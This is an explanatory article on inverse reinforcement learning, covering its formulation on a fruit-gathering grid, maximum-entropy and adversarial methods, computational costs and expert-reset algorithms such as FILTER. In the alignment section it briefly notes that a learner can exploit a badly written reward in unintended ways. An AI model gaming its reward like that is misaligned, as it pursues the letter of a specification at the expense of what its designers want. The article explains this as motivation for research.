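# Inverse reinforcement learning from past experience

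## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's reward function, a numerical statement of what it wants, from its observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies the reward and an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as possible. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and he and Andrew Ng presented three algorithms for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

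Researchers have since applied IRL to self-driving cars, which have to anticipate the drivers and pedestrians around them, and to machines that assist people. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) write that the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

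Few projects have 110 million trips to learn from, and IRL from scratch tends to need many observations and a lot of computation. Even then, more than one reward usually fits what the agent did. Earlier experience can reduce the data and computation needed, and can sometimes narrow the set of rewards that fit.

### An agent on a grid

Most work on IRL describes an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount. The definitions here follow the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). For example, an agent might gather red, orange and green fruit on a five-by-five grid.

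The state is everything that matters for what happens next, which here means the agent's cell and the remaining fruits. The actions are steps up, down, left and right, and the agent picks a fruit by entering its cell. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Every step succeeds on this grid, but on a slippery grid a step might sometimes move the agent sideways. The reward is the number the agent receives for taking an action in a state. In this example, a red fruit gives a reward of 1, an orange fruit gives 0.5, and a green fruit or an empty cell gives 0. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a fruit picked one step later counts for nine-tenths as much.

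A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The action value Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

Suppose an orange fruit is one cell to the agent's left, a red fruit is three cells to its right, and a green fruit is two cells above it. If the agent steps left, it gets 0.5 immediately and reaches the red fruit four steps later, which adds 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, so Q(left) ≈ 1.156. If it goes right, it reaches the red fruit on its third step, which gives 0.9² = 0.81, and the orange fruit four steps later, which adds 0.5 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.266, so Q(right) ≈ 1.076. The best policy is therefore to go left, even though the agent likes red twice as much as orange.

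### The inverse problem

Suppose an observer sees the agent step left to the orange fruit, cross the row to the red one, and leave the green one alone. This record of states and actions, without the rewards, is called a demonstration. It does not show that the agent prefers orange to red. What the observer can infer depends on what it assumes about the agent. If the agent acts optimally, discounts at 0.9 and values red at 1, then stepping left first shows only that orange is worth at least about 0.33. The record sets no upper limit, because an agent that valued orange ten times as much as red would have acted the same way. Watching the agent with the fruits in other places could narrow the range.

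In the classic statement of the problem, repeated in *Inverse reinforcement learning conditioned on brain scan* (2019), the task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. Ng and Russell made this precise for Markov decision processes. Their observer knows everything about the process except the reward, and has either the agent's whole policy or, more realistically, only a sample of its demonstrations. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind, according to Rawat and Rust: modelling how humans and animals learn, and building agents that behave successfully in a given domain.

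Ng and Russell also worked out exactly which rewards make an observed policy optimal, and the answer exposes a difficulty at once. Jordan Alexander sets out their condition in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Let R list the reward of every state, let P₁ hold the transition probabilities under the actions the agent actually takes, and let Pₐ hold those under some alternative action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every alternative,

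(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the return the agent can expect from each state if it keeps following its current policy. The inequality therefore requires the agent's own action to lead, on average, to next states at least as good as those any other action leads to. If every reward is zero, the left side is zero for any policy, so the inequality always holds. An agent that gains nothing from any fruit loses nothing by going left, going right or standing in a corner, so the hypothesis that it wants nothing fits every demonstration.

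*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a constant reward makes all behaviour equally good, and that multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. An IRL method therefore needs another principle for choosing among the rewards that fit what the agent does. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the agent's action beats the next best by a wide margin and, among those, rewards that are small and mostly zero. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes mistaken, so the agent's actions may not clearly beat the alternatives, and later researchers turned to probabilistic methods. The best known is maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the probability of an agent choosing a course of action rises exponentially with its total reward.

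### Copying the actions instead

An observer who only wants to reproduce a skill could copy the behaviour without inferring the reward. The simplest way is behaviour cloning, which trains a model on pairs of states and expert actions to predict the action from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning and needs no interaction with the environment during training.

A learner that copies an expert can compound its own errors once it starts to act. A small error takes it to a state the expert rarely visited, where it has little data. It then makes a larger error, which takes it further from anything in the demonstrations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes a standard remedy, the DAGGER algorithm, in which the learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in the states it reached, and the learner is retrained on the enlarged data. This works well across many tasks but takes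 more of the expert's time.

Copying has a second limit, which more data of the same kind does not remove. A clone trained on the fruit demonstration learns to step left from the starting cell. If the orange fruit is moved to a far corner, the clone still steps left, into an empty cell, because it has no basis for doing anything else. An observer who has worked out what each fruit is worth can instead plan a new route. Ng and Russell had this in mind when they called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, adds that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, whereas a learner with the right reward can look for better ways to earn it.

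Economists make the same distinction between models that summarise behaviour and models that recover preferences. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data show almost nothing about what people do under a low tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same owners would choose under other rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. A summary of past choices could not have produced this forecast, but its accuracy depends on how well the preferences were estimated.

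Fu and colleagues (2018), whose work Rawat and Rust also report, ran a more direct test in robotics. They trained a four-legged robot "ant" by adversarial imitation, in which a policy learns until a classifier can no longer separate its behaviour from the expert's. This ant failed completely when two of its legs were disabled. Their own method recovered a reward separate from the mechanics of the original body, and with that reward the ant developed a new crawling gait, though only after further training.

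Transfer can also fail. An observer of the fruit gatherer might conclude that the agent likes the left-hand cell, not the fruit in it. That reward fits the demonstration just as well but misleads once the fruit moves. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, says that in route planning, a learned taste for safe roads carries over to a new destination only if it captures a stable preference rather than the congestion, sensor faults or road layout of one city. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) claim only that a reward can "in principle" transfer to unseen dynamics, whereas a cloned policy stays tied to the dynamics it was trained on.

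### Why alignment researchers took it up

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Writing those wants down as a reward function is hard even for small chores. Rawat and Rust quote Christiano and colleagues (2017), who note that there is no obvious reward to use to "train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg". A learner can also exploit a badly written reward in ways its designer never intended. IRL suggests that the machine could instead learn what people want by watching them.

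Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a game between a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines the payoff for both, but the robot does not know it at the start. They proved that a human who acts as they would if pursuing the reward alone is not playing optimally, because the best play can include teaching the robot. This result is relevant to a weakness of plain IRL, which treats every action as an attempt to get the reward directly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* illustrates the weakness with the example of a person who wants coffee at eight every morning. They can say so in one sentence, but demonstrating it would mean getting up to make coffee several days in a row.

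### Three costs

Inferring a reward uses demonstrations, interaction with the environment, and computation. A method that needs less of one often needs more of another.

Demonstrations usually take the most effort to collect, because they require a person's time and often an expert's. Villin and colleagues observe that in a robotics laboratory, changing an object's weight or friction is easy, but every demonstration needs a skilled operator. They therefore let the learner choose the conditions under which the expert performs, and learn rewards that transfer equally well with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared against.

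Many IRL methods need interaction, meaning the learner's own practice, because they test a guessed reward by letting an agent act on it. These trials are safe and cheap in a good simulator, but exploratory mistakes can be expensive or dangerous on a physical robot working next to people.

IRL takes a lot of computation because judging a guessed reward requires working out what an agent with that reward would do, which is itself a planning problem. Standard IRL solves this problem, or at least works on it some more, after each change to the guess. This repeated planning or reinforcement learning is called the inner loop. According to Rawat and Rust, each sweep of the simplest planning method, without shortcuts, takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The fruit grid has 200 states (25 positions times 8 combinations of remaining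 fruit), so with four actions a sweep takes about 160,000 operations, which a computer does instantly. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A robot arm with six joints, each divided into only ten positions, has a million states, and with four actions one sweep takes about four trillion operations. Planning takes many sweeps, and the inner loop repeats the planning for every new guess.

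### Four kinds of past experience

People seem to avoid much of this effort. Someone who sees a person walk towards a wall assumes that the person is about to switch off the light, not that they want to stand at that spot. *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) uses this example to argue that people read intentions quickly because long experience has taught them which goals are plausible. A learner with suitable experience might also infer goals quickly.

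Past experience can take several forms. Recorded transitions can replace new trials. Demonstrations of other tasks can teach a learner which goals are typical in a domain, and training on many past IRL problems in this way is called meta-IRL. Meta-IRL needs many demonstrations up front before it can reduce the number needed for a new task, so Abdulhai and colleagues let the observer practise several rewarded tasks itself, which requires only a simulator. Their method, BASIS, then inferred a new agent's reward from fewer than 100 demonstrations. An observer can also explore without any rewards and learn to produce a policy for any reward it later considers.

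All four require work before the new inference begins. This work is most worthwhile when many agents share one environment or when demonstrations of the new goal are scarce.

| Past experience | What it requires | Cost it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data on the same task | Recorded states, actions and next states that cover the relevant parts of the environment | Interaction |
| Demonstrations of other tasks | Many earlier demonstrations, from tasks related to the new one | Demonstrations of the new task |
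| The observer's own rewarded learning | A simulator or other safe place to practise, and several training tasks with known rewards | Demonstrations of the new task |
| Reward-free exploration | Broad exploration of the environment and a large amount of computation in advance | Computation in the inner loop |

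## How maximum-entropy IRL turns demonstrations into a reward

Many methods that reuse past experience start from maximum-entropy IRL, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes as the most popular form of IRL. The observer assumes that the agent usually, but not always, picks the better course of action, and searches for the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. The method grew out of the simpler idea of matching what the agent collects.

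### Matching feature totals

A few demonstrations cannot settle a separate reward for each of thousands of states. Observers therefore usually describe each state and action with a short list of numbers, the features φ(s, a), and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

The weights form the preference vector w, which represents the agent's goal. The fruit gatherer needs only three features, one per colour. Each equals 1 when a step picks a fruit of that colour and 0 otherwise. Its preference vector is (1, 0.5, 0).

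With a reward of this kind, the expected return of a policy π is w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the expected discounted sum of the features, E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]. If the gatherer goes left first, it picks the orange fruit at once and the red one four steps later, so its feature totals are (0.656, 1, 0) and its return is 0.656 + 0.5 = 1.156, as before. If it goes right first, its totals are (0.81, 0.531, 0) and its return is 1.076.

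In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) noticed that a learner whose feature totals equal the expert's therefore earns the same return as the expert, whatever w is. The learner can thus perform as well as the expert without knowing what the expert wants. If the two lists of totals are instead only within a distance ε of each other, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, their returns differ by at most ε.

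Their algorithm finds such a learner in rounds. In each round, it picks the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls below ε, at which point a mixture of the listed policies comes within ε of the expert's totals.

Abbeel and Ng also calculated how many demonstrations are enough. For k features and a permitted failure probability δ, the number is 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ). With three features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 287,000. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, useful mainly for showing that the requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and with the square of the precision, 1/ε.

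They state that the algorithm need not recover the expert's reward, which is acceptable for imitating the expert but not for learning the expert's goal.

### From matching to probabilities

Feature matching doesn't determine a unique reward or policy, because many rewards make the same policy optimal, and many policies, or mixtures of policies, produce the same feature totals. Imperfect behaviour makes the problem harder. If an agent takes red eight times out of ten and orange twice, assuming it is strictly optimal implies that it values the two equally, which ignores how much more often it chose red.

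In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) use a principle from statistics to choose among policies. Of the probability distributions over trajectories that match the observed feature totals, they take the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), where τ is a trajectory. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice adds no preference between trajectories beyond what the totals require.

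The form of the distribution follows from a short calculation. Let f(τ) be the sum of the features along trajectory τ, without discounting for now, and let f̃ be the average of these sums over the demonstrations. The task is to maximise the entropy subject to two constraints: Σ P(τ)f(τ) = f̃, and the probabilities add up to 1. Attach a multiplier w to the first constraint and η to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero. This gives −log P(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) + η = 0, and therefore

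P(τ | w) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f(τ)) over all possible trajectories. The multipliers play the part of the preference vector, since w · f(τ) is the trajectory's return. Two trajectories with the same return are equally probable, and one extra unit of return makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.72 times as probable.

Fitting w is now a standard problem in statistics. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

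L(w) = w · f̃ − log Z(w),

and its gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest, is

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(τ | w) f(τ).

The second term appears because differentiating log Z(w) gives the average of f(τ) under the current distribution. The gradient is the observed feature totals minus the totals expected under the current weights. If the agent collected more red fruit than expected, the weight on red goes up. When transitions are deterministic, L has no local maxima below the global maximum, so gradient ascent leads to the best fit. At the best fit, the observed and expected totals match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

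### Ten choices of fruit

A one-step example shows what such a fit can and cannot determine. Suppose an agent chooses ten times from a bowl that always holds one red, one orange and one green fruit. It takes red eight times, orange twice and green never. Each choice is a complete trajectory, so the probability of choosing a colour is exp(w) for that colour divided by the sum of exp(w) over all three colours.

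| | Red | Orange | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Predicted share at w = (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Gradient (observed minus predicted) | 0.467 | −0.133 | −0.333 |
| Predicted share after adding the gradient to w | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.225 |

One step moves the prediction about a third of the way to the observed value for green, and further for red and orange. Repeated steps bring the predicted ratio of red to orange towards the observed 4 to 1, which fixes the difference between their weights at w_red − w_orange = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

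Lowering w_green, the weight on green, always makes ten choices without green slightly more probable, so the weight keeps falling towards minus infinity. The data hardly support such a strong conclusion, because an agent that took green once in twenty choices on average would still go ten choices without it about 60 per cent of the time. The extreme weights also barely improve the fit. Cutting the predicted share of green from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the log-likelihood of all ten choices by only 0.09.

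The fit also does not determine the overall level of the weights. Adding 5 to all three multiplies the top and bottom of every fraction by e⁵, so the probabilities stay the same. Observing more choices would give green a finite weight if the agent ever took it, but would never determine the level.

An observer with little data therefore needs a prior or a penalty. One common penalty subtracts half the sum of the squared weights from the total log-likelihood. This amounts to assuming in advance that each weight comes from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The best fit is then w ≈ (1.06, −0.12, −0.94), which predicts shares of 69, 21 and 9 per cent. Green now has a moderate negative weight, and the gap between red and orange shrinks from 1.39 to 1.18. The weights add up to zero only because of the penalty. Ziebart and colleagues used a training method that works like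 a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights. There are theoretical reasons to use such a penalty when the observed totals are uncertain.

The bell curve in this example is an arbitrary choice of prior. An observer who had watched other agents choose fruit could replace it with a better one.

### When choices have later consequences

On the fruit grid, a step matters mostly for where it leads. Listing every trajectory to compute Z(w) is hopeless there, because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. A pair of equations, the soft Bellman equations, does the work state by state:

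Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the next state, and the expectation runs over the states that might follow. The resulting policy is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)),

where b runs over all the actions available in s. The ordinary Bellman equation has the same structure, but in it V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a "soft" maximum, which lies between the largest value and that value plus the logarithm of the number of actions.

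*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) derives these equations from an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for the entropy of its choices. At each state, the agent picks action probabilities q to maximise Σ qₐQ(s, a) − Σ qₐ log qₐ. Setting the derivative to zero makes each qₐ proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), which is the policy above. Substituting that policy into the objective gives the soft maximum.

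These equations agree with the trajectory formula. Without discounting or random transitions, Q(s, a) − V(s) equals r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s). Multiplying the action probabilities along a trajectory adds these terms in the exponent. The intermediate values cancel, leaving exp(return)/exp(V(s₀)), so Z(w) is exp(V(s₀)). With discounting, Gleave and Toyer show that the discounted observed feature totals minus the discounted predicted totals are still the gradient of a version of the likelihood that gives later choices less weight.

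The soft maximum changes predictions even in simple cases. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road. Applying the exponential rule to ordinary Q-values gives an even split at the first junction, so the separate route gets half the traffic and the other two get a quarter each. In the soft equations, the shared road is worth log 2 more because it leads to two good routes, so two-thirds of the traffic takes it and each route gets a third.

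When transitions are random, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiply exp(return) by the probabilities of the transitions along the trajectory, an approximation they justified by assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer give an example in which it fails. A safe path reaches a goal with reward 1 in two steps, while a shortcut reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise lands the agent in a state with reward −100. The approximation gives the successful shortcut a weight of ½e¹ ≈ 1.36 and the failed one a weight of almost zero, as if the agent could choose which outcome occurs. The safe path has a weight of e^γ, where γ is the discount factor, and this is smaller than 1.36 when γ is below about 0.31. The formula then predicts that the agent will usually take the shortcut, even though its expected reward is −49.5.

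The soft Bellman equations avoid this mistake because they average over the next states before taking any exponential. In 2010 Ziebart reformulated the method this way and called it maximum causal entropy IRL. Gleave and Toyer recommend this version whenever transitions are random. It is equivalent to the original version when transitions are deterministic.

The observer can now learn from the scale of the rewards, which made no difference when choices were assumed to be perfect. Two actions whose soft Q-values differ by 0.08 get probabilities of 52 and 48 per cent. If the gap were ten times as large, the probabilities would be 69 and 31 per cent. Large weights therefore describe an agent that chooses consistently, while small weights describe one that is close to indifferent or often makes mistakes.

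Economists had derived the same equations from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always takes the best action, but its payoff includes a random term that only the agent can see. For example, a driver may take a slower road because they know about a parade. Kang proves that if this term follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) centred on zero, the model predicts exactly the same behaviour as maximum-entropy IRL. An observer therefore cannot determine from states and actions alone whether the agent chooses noisily or has hidden reasons.

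### The loop and its cost

The full method is a loop:

1. Choose starting weights w.
2. Apply the soft Bellman equations repeatedly until the Q-values stop changing, which gives the policy for w.
3. Run this policy forward from the starting states to find its expected feature totals.
4. Subtract these totals from those in the demonstrations, and move w a small step in the direction of the difference.
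5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the difference is close to zero.

The algorithm uses the demonstrations only through their feature totals, which the observer computes once. Nearly all the computation is in step 2, the inner loop, because every change to w changes the Q-values of every state from which the agent can reach the affected rewards.

The work this takes depends on the discount. Each sweep through the equations multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so reducing it a thousandfold takes up to 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99. On the fruit grid, one sweep takes about 160,000 operations, so 66 sweeps take about 10 million. A hundred updates of w take about a billion, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The robot arm with a million states would need about 260 trillion operations for each update and 26 quadrillion for a hundred.

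Policy iteration, another planning method, usually needs only a few rounds. But according to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in each round grows with the cube of the number of states, which for the arm is a billion billion. Starting each inner loop from the previous answer or stopping it early saves some of this work.

Maximum-entropy IRL can handle large problems when their structure is simple. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their road network had over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (transitions at junctions). Each transition leads to exactly one next segment, so a sweep doesn't have to average over possible next states. They also reduced the computation by considering only reasonably good routes. Each destination made a slightly different decision problem,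 but they assumed that the drivers' preferences stayed the same, so they could use every trip to learn one preference vector with 22 features.

The maximum-entropy model was trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted routes for the remaining 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route and 77.3 per cent for the rule based on ordinary Q-values. Learning preferences therefore accounted for most of the improvement over the fastest route, and the maximum-entropy model itself added only about 1.5 points. The test measures how well the learned weights predict routes, but it can't show whether they match the drivers' true weights, which are unknown.

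### Replacing the planner with a trained policy

Step 2 requires a table of states and known transition probabilities. Neither is available for a walking robot, because its joint angles vary continuously and its designers may have no exact model of how its feet meet the ground. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) note in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* that Z(w) is intractable in such cases.

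Adversarial IRL (AIRL) gets round this by training a policy alongside the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it and used it in the experiment with the disabled robot ant. AIRL has two parts: a policy π, which generates behaviour, and a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the expert and not from π. The discriminator has a special form:

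D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The function f, usually a neural network, is the only part of D that training adjusts directly. The current policy supplies π(a | s). Training repeats four steps:

1. Let the policy act, and record what it does.
2. Adjust f so that D separates the expert's actions from the policy's more accurately.
3. Give the policy a reward of log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) for each action.
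4. Improve the policy on this reward with any standard reinforcement learning method.

The reward in the third step simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The first term is the learned reward, and the second, averaged over the policy's actions, is the entropy bonus from the soft Bellman equations. The policy therefore learns to solve the same problem as the inner loop, but by trial and error instead of exact planning.

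In the bowl of fruit example, suppose the policy starts by picking each colour a third of the time, while the expert picks red with probability 0.8 and orange with probability 0.2. The best discriminator has exp(f) equal to the expert's probability, so D(red) = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.333) ≈ 0.71. The policy then receives a reward of log(0.8/0.333) ≈ 0.88 for red and log(0.2/0.333) ≈ −0.51 for orange, so it shifts towards red. Once the policy matches the expert, D is ½ for both colours because their choices are indistinguishable. The values of f remain log 0.8 for red and log 0.2 for orange, which again differ by log 4.

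Plain adversarial imitation, the method that failed on the ant, uses a discriminator without this structure. When training succeeds, the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, which leaves no reward to carry over to a new setting.

AIRL keeps the inner loop but improves the policy by only a few steps after each change to f, whereas exact planning would compute a full solution each time. However, the learner has to act in the environment, so AIRL replaces some of the computation with interaction.

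In problems with more than one step, f has a drawback as a description of the agent's goal. At the end of training it equals Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how good an action is in the environment where the expert acted. That mixes what the agent wants with how its surroundings work. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g and a correction h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

If transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected, then g provably equals the true reward up to an added constant.

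The researchers tested the split on small, randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one state and 0 elsewhere. The version with g(s) recovered this reward, but a version whose reward could also depend on the action did not. After the researchers changed the transition probabilities, a policy trained on g(s) was still optimal, while one trained on the action-dependent reward did little better than random choice. These problems involved chance, so the method can work outside the conditions of the proof. However, a reward that depends only on the state cannot represent a dislike of particular actions.

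### Current practice

Adversarial training has a reputation for instability, because each change to the policy or the discriminator changes the other's training problem. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, say that it is also sensitive to its settings, which makes the recovered reward unreliable. Newer methods drop the discriminator and go back to maximizing the likelihood. They replace the nested loop with a single loop that alternates one round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward. The gradient is still the difference between the expert's features and the current policy's, and if the reward is a neural network, the network's derivatives take the place of the features.

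Chen and colleagues found that several methods with different names all maximise this likelihood, explicitly or implicitly. Some learn only a Q-function and then derive the reward from it. This saves computation, but the resulting reward mixes goal and environment, as AIRL's f does. Others learn the reward directly, which takes more computation, but the reward tends to transfer better.

A gradient step can still overshoot and make the fit worse. Chen and colleagues limit how much the reward can change at each update and prove that the likelihood then never falls. The proof assumes that the learner computes the policy for each reward exactly, which is infeasible in large problems, so their practical algorithm, PIRO, adapts its step size instead. In tests on simulated robots and recorded animal behaviour, PIRO matched or beat the leading methods at recovering rewards and imitating the expert.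 It still has to interact with the environment to learn, and it starts from scratch with every new agent.

### Two measures of success

Researchers who test IRL usually write the true reward themselves, train an expert on it, and hide it from the learner. They can then score the result in two ways.

The value difference is how much less true reward the learned policy earns than the expert's:

value difference = E[return of the expert's policy] − E[return of the learned policy],

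with both returns computed from the true reward. For rewards built from features, this is w · (μ_expert − μ_learned), the quantity that Abbeel and Ng bounded. If an observer of the fruit gatherer infers a reward that sends its own agent to the right first, the value difference is 1.156 − 1.076 = 0.08.

The other measure, the squared error in the predicted reward, compares the rewards directly. It is the average of (r̂(s, a) − r(s, a))² over a set of states and actions, where r̂ is the inferred reward. An observer who guesses 0.8, 0.6 and 0 for fruits worth 1, 0.5 and 0 has a squared error of (0.04 + 0.01 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.017. This measure can be misleading because adding 10 to every weight in the bowl example would make the error very large without changing any choice.

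The value difference can also mislead, because a policy may do well for reasons unrelated to the inferred reward. Gleave and Toyer warn about simulations that end as soon as a robot falls over. Many IRL programs implicitly assign zero reward to everything after the fall, and some of them can produce only positive rewards before it, so any reward they learn favours staying upright. In Hopper, a standard test with a one-legged robot, a constant positive reward until the fall is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing methods on episodes of fixed length, where a learner gains nothing merely by keeping the episode going.

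## Reusing stored data inside the reward-learning loop

A learner that doesn't know how its environment responds to its actions can only run the inner loop by trial and error. Several methods shorten this search by reusing data the learner already has on the task, including the demonstrations and its own earlier attempts.

### A tree with a million leaves

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a binary tree to show how much searching a wrong guess about the reward can cause. If the learner turns left or right 20 times from the root, it ends at one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. Only the leftmost leaf carries a true reward, and the expert always goes left. The guessed reward might be 1 at both the expert's leaf and some other leaf. The learner can compute the guessed reward of any leaf it reaches, but it doesn't know beforehand where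 its turns lead, and ordinary reinforcement learning gives it no reason to try the expert's route first. In the worst case it visits almost every leaf, which takes about 21 million steps. The next update may move the spurious reward to a different leaf and set off another search.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem about this kind of example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*. With |A| actions and T steps, two standard forms of IRL can need a number of interactions proportional to |A|^T before the learner earns even half of the best possible return. With two actions, going from 20 steps to 40 raises the number of leaves from about a million to 1.1 trillion. Adversarial methods that improve the policy only slightly between guesses at the reward still have to solve a potentially hard exploration problem at least once, as Ren, Swamy and colleagues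 (2024) point out in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Most of this exploration is unnecessary because the learner only has to do as well as the expert, and the demonstrations already contain the states the expert visited.

### Restarting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues use that list to decide where the learner starts. Their simplest version works backwards from the end of the task. In the tree, it places the learner in the expert's last state before the leaves and tries both turns. Left earns the reward, so the learner fixes left as its final turn. The algorithm then moves back one state, tries both turns there, follows the turn it has already fixed, and continues this way to the root. The search takes 40 short runs and 420 steps.

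This version learns a separate policy for every step, which becomes a burden in long tasks. A second version trains a single policy, and the practical algorithm, FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets), builds on it. FILTER repeats five steps:

1. Pick a random time in the task. With probability α, place the learner in a state that the expert occupied at that time. Otherwise, let the learner get there by following its own policy from the usual start.
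2. Take one random action, then follow the current policy to the end.
3. Compare complete runs of the learner with the demonstrations, and choose the reward that best separates them.
4. Add up this reward over each run from step 2, which gives an estimate of the Q-value of the random action.
5. Shift the policy towards actions with high estimates, using the runs from earlier rounds as well.

When every run starts from an expert state (α = 1), Swamy and colleagues prove that the number of interactions needed per round grows at most in proportion to T³|A|²/ε², times a logarithm, where ε is the permitted error. This growth is polynomial in the number of steps, not exponential. The bound is loose, so the advantage appears only in long tasks. Ignoring constant factors, with ε = 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the bound is about 98 million interactions per round for the 20-step tree, which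 is more than an exhaustive search would need. For a 40-step tree it is about 1.5 billion, compared with 44 trillion for an exhaustive search.

Restarts also make some mistakes look smaller in training. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, and the learner's policy steps off a cliff in the first state with probability 0.1, after which it loses 1 at every step. On average it loses 10 per run. But if restarts are spread evenly over the task, only one run in a hundred begins in that first state, so the average training error per step is 0.001. In general, an average training error of ε̄ can lead to a loss of ε̄T² over a task of T steps, here 0.001 × 100² = 10. Swamy and colleagues prove that no better guarantee is possible with restarts alone. If every run began at the usual start, the same mistake would produce a training error of 0.1, and the loss would grow only in proportion to T.

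Behaviour cloning has the same worst-case bound as the restarts and needs no interaction, but the restarts let the learner find out what its own later choices do. For example, suppose a track has three rows, the agent earns a reward for staying in the top two, and the expert always keeps to the middle. If the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row, a clone still goes straight on the first step, as the expert did. A learner that tries out its actions discovers that it can move up first, so that a later slip lands it in the middle row.

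FILTER mixes expert starts with ordinary starts to limit compounding errors while still reducing exploration. Its loss is at most the smaller of two bounds, ε̄T² for expert starts and one proportional to T for ordinary starts. However, Swamy and colleagues could not prove that training on the mixture makes both errors small with polynomial complexity.

FILTER was tested on simulated walking robots and on mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross, with 25 demonstrations per task. Cloning alone matches the expert on the walking tasks with this much data, so those tasks were made harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. FILTER found good policies with fewer interactions than a strong version of standard IRL on four of the five tasks. Starting half the runs from expert states worked best for walking, while starting all of them there worked best in the mazes, where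 exploration is harder. The interaction counts cover only policy improvement, not the separate complete runs that both methods made to update the reward.

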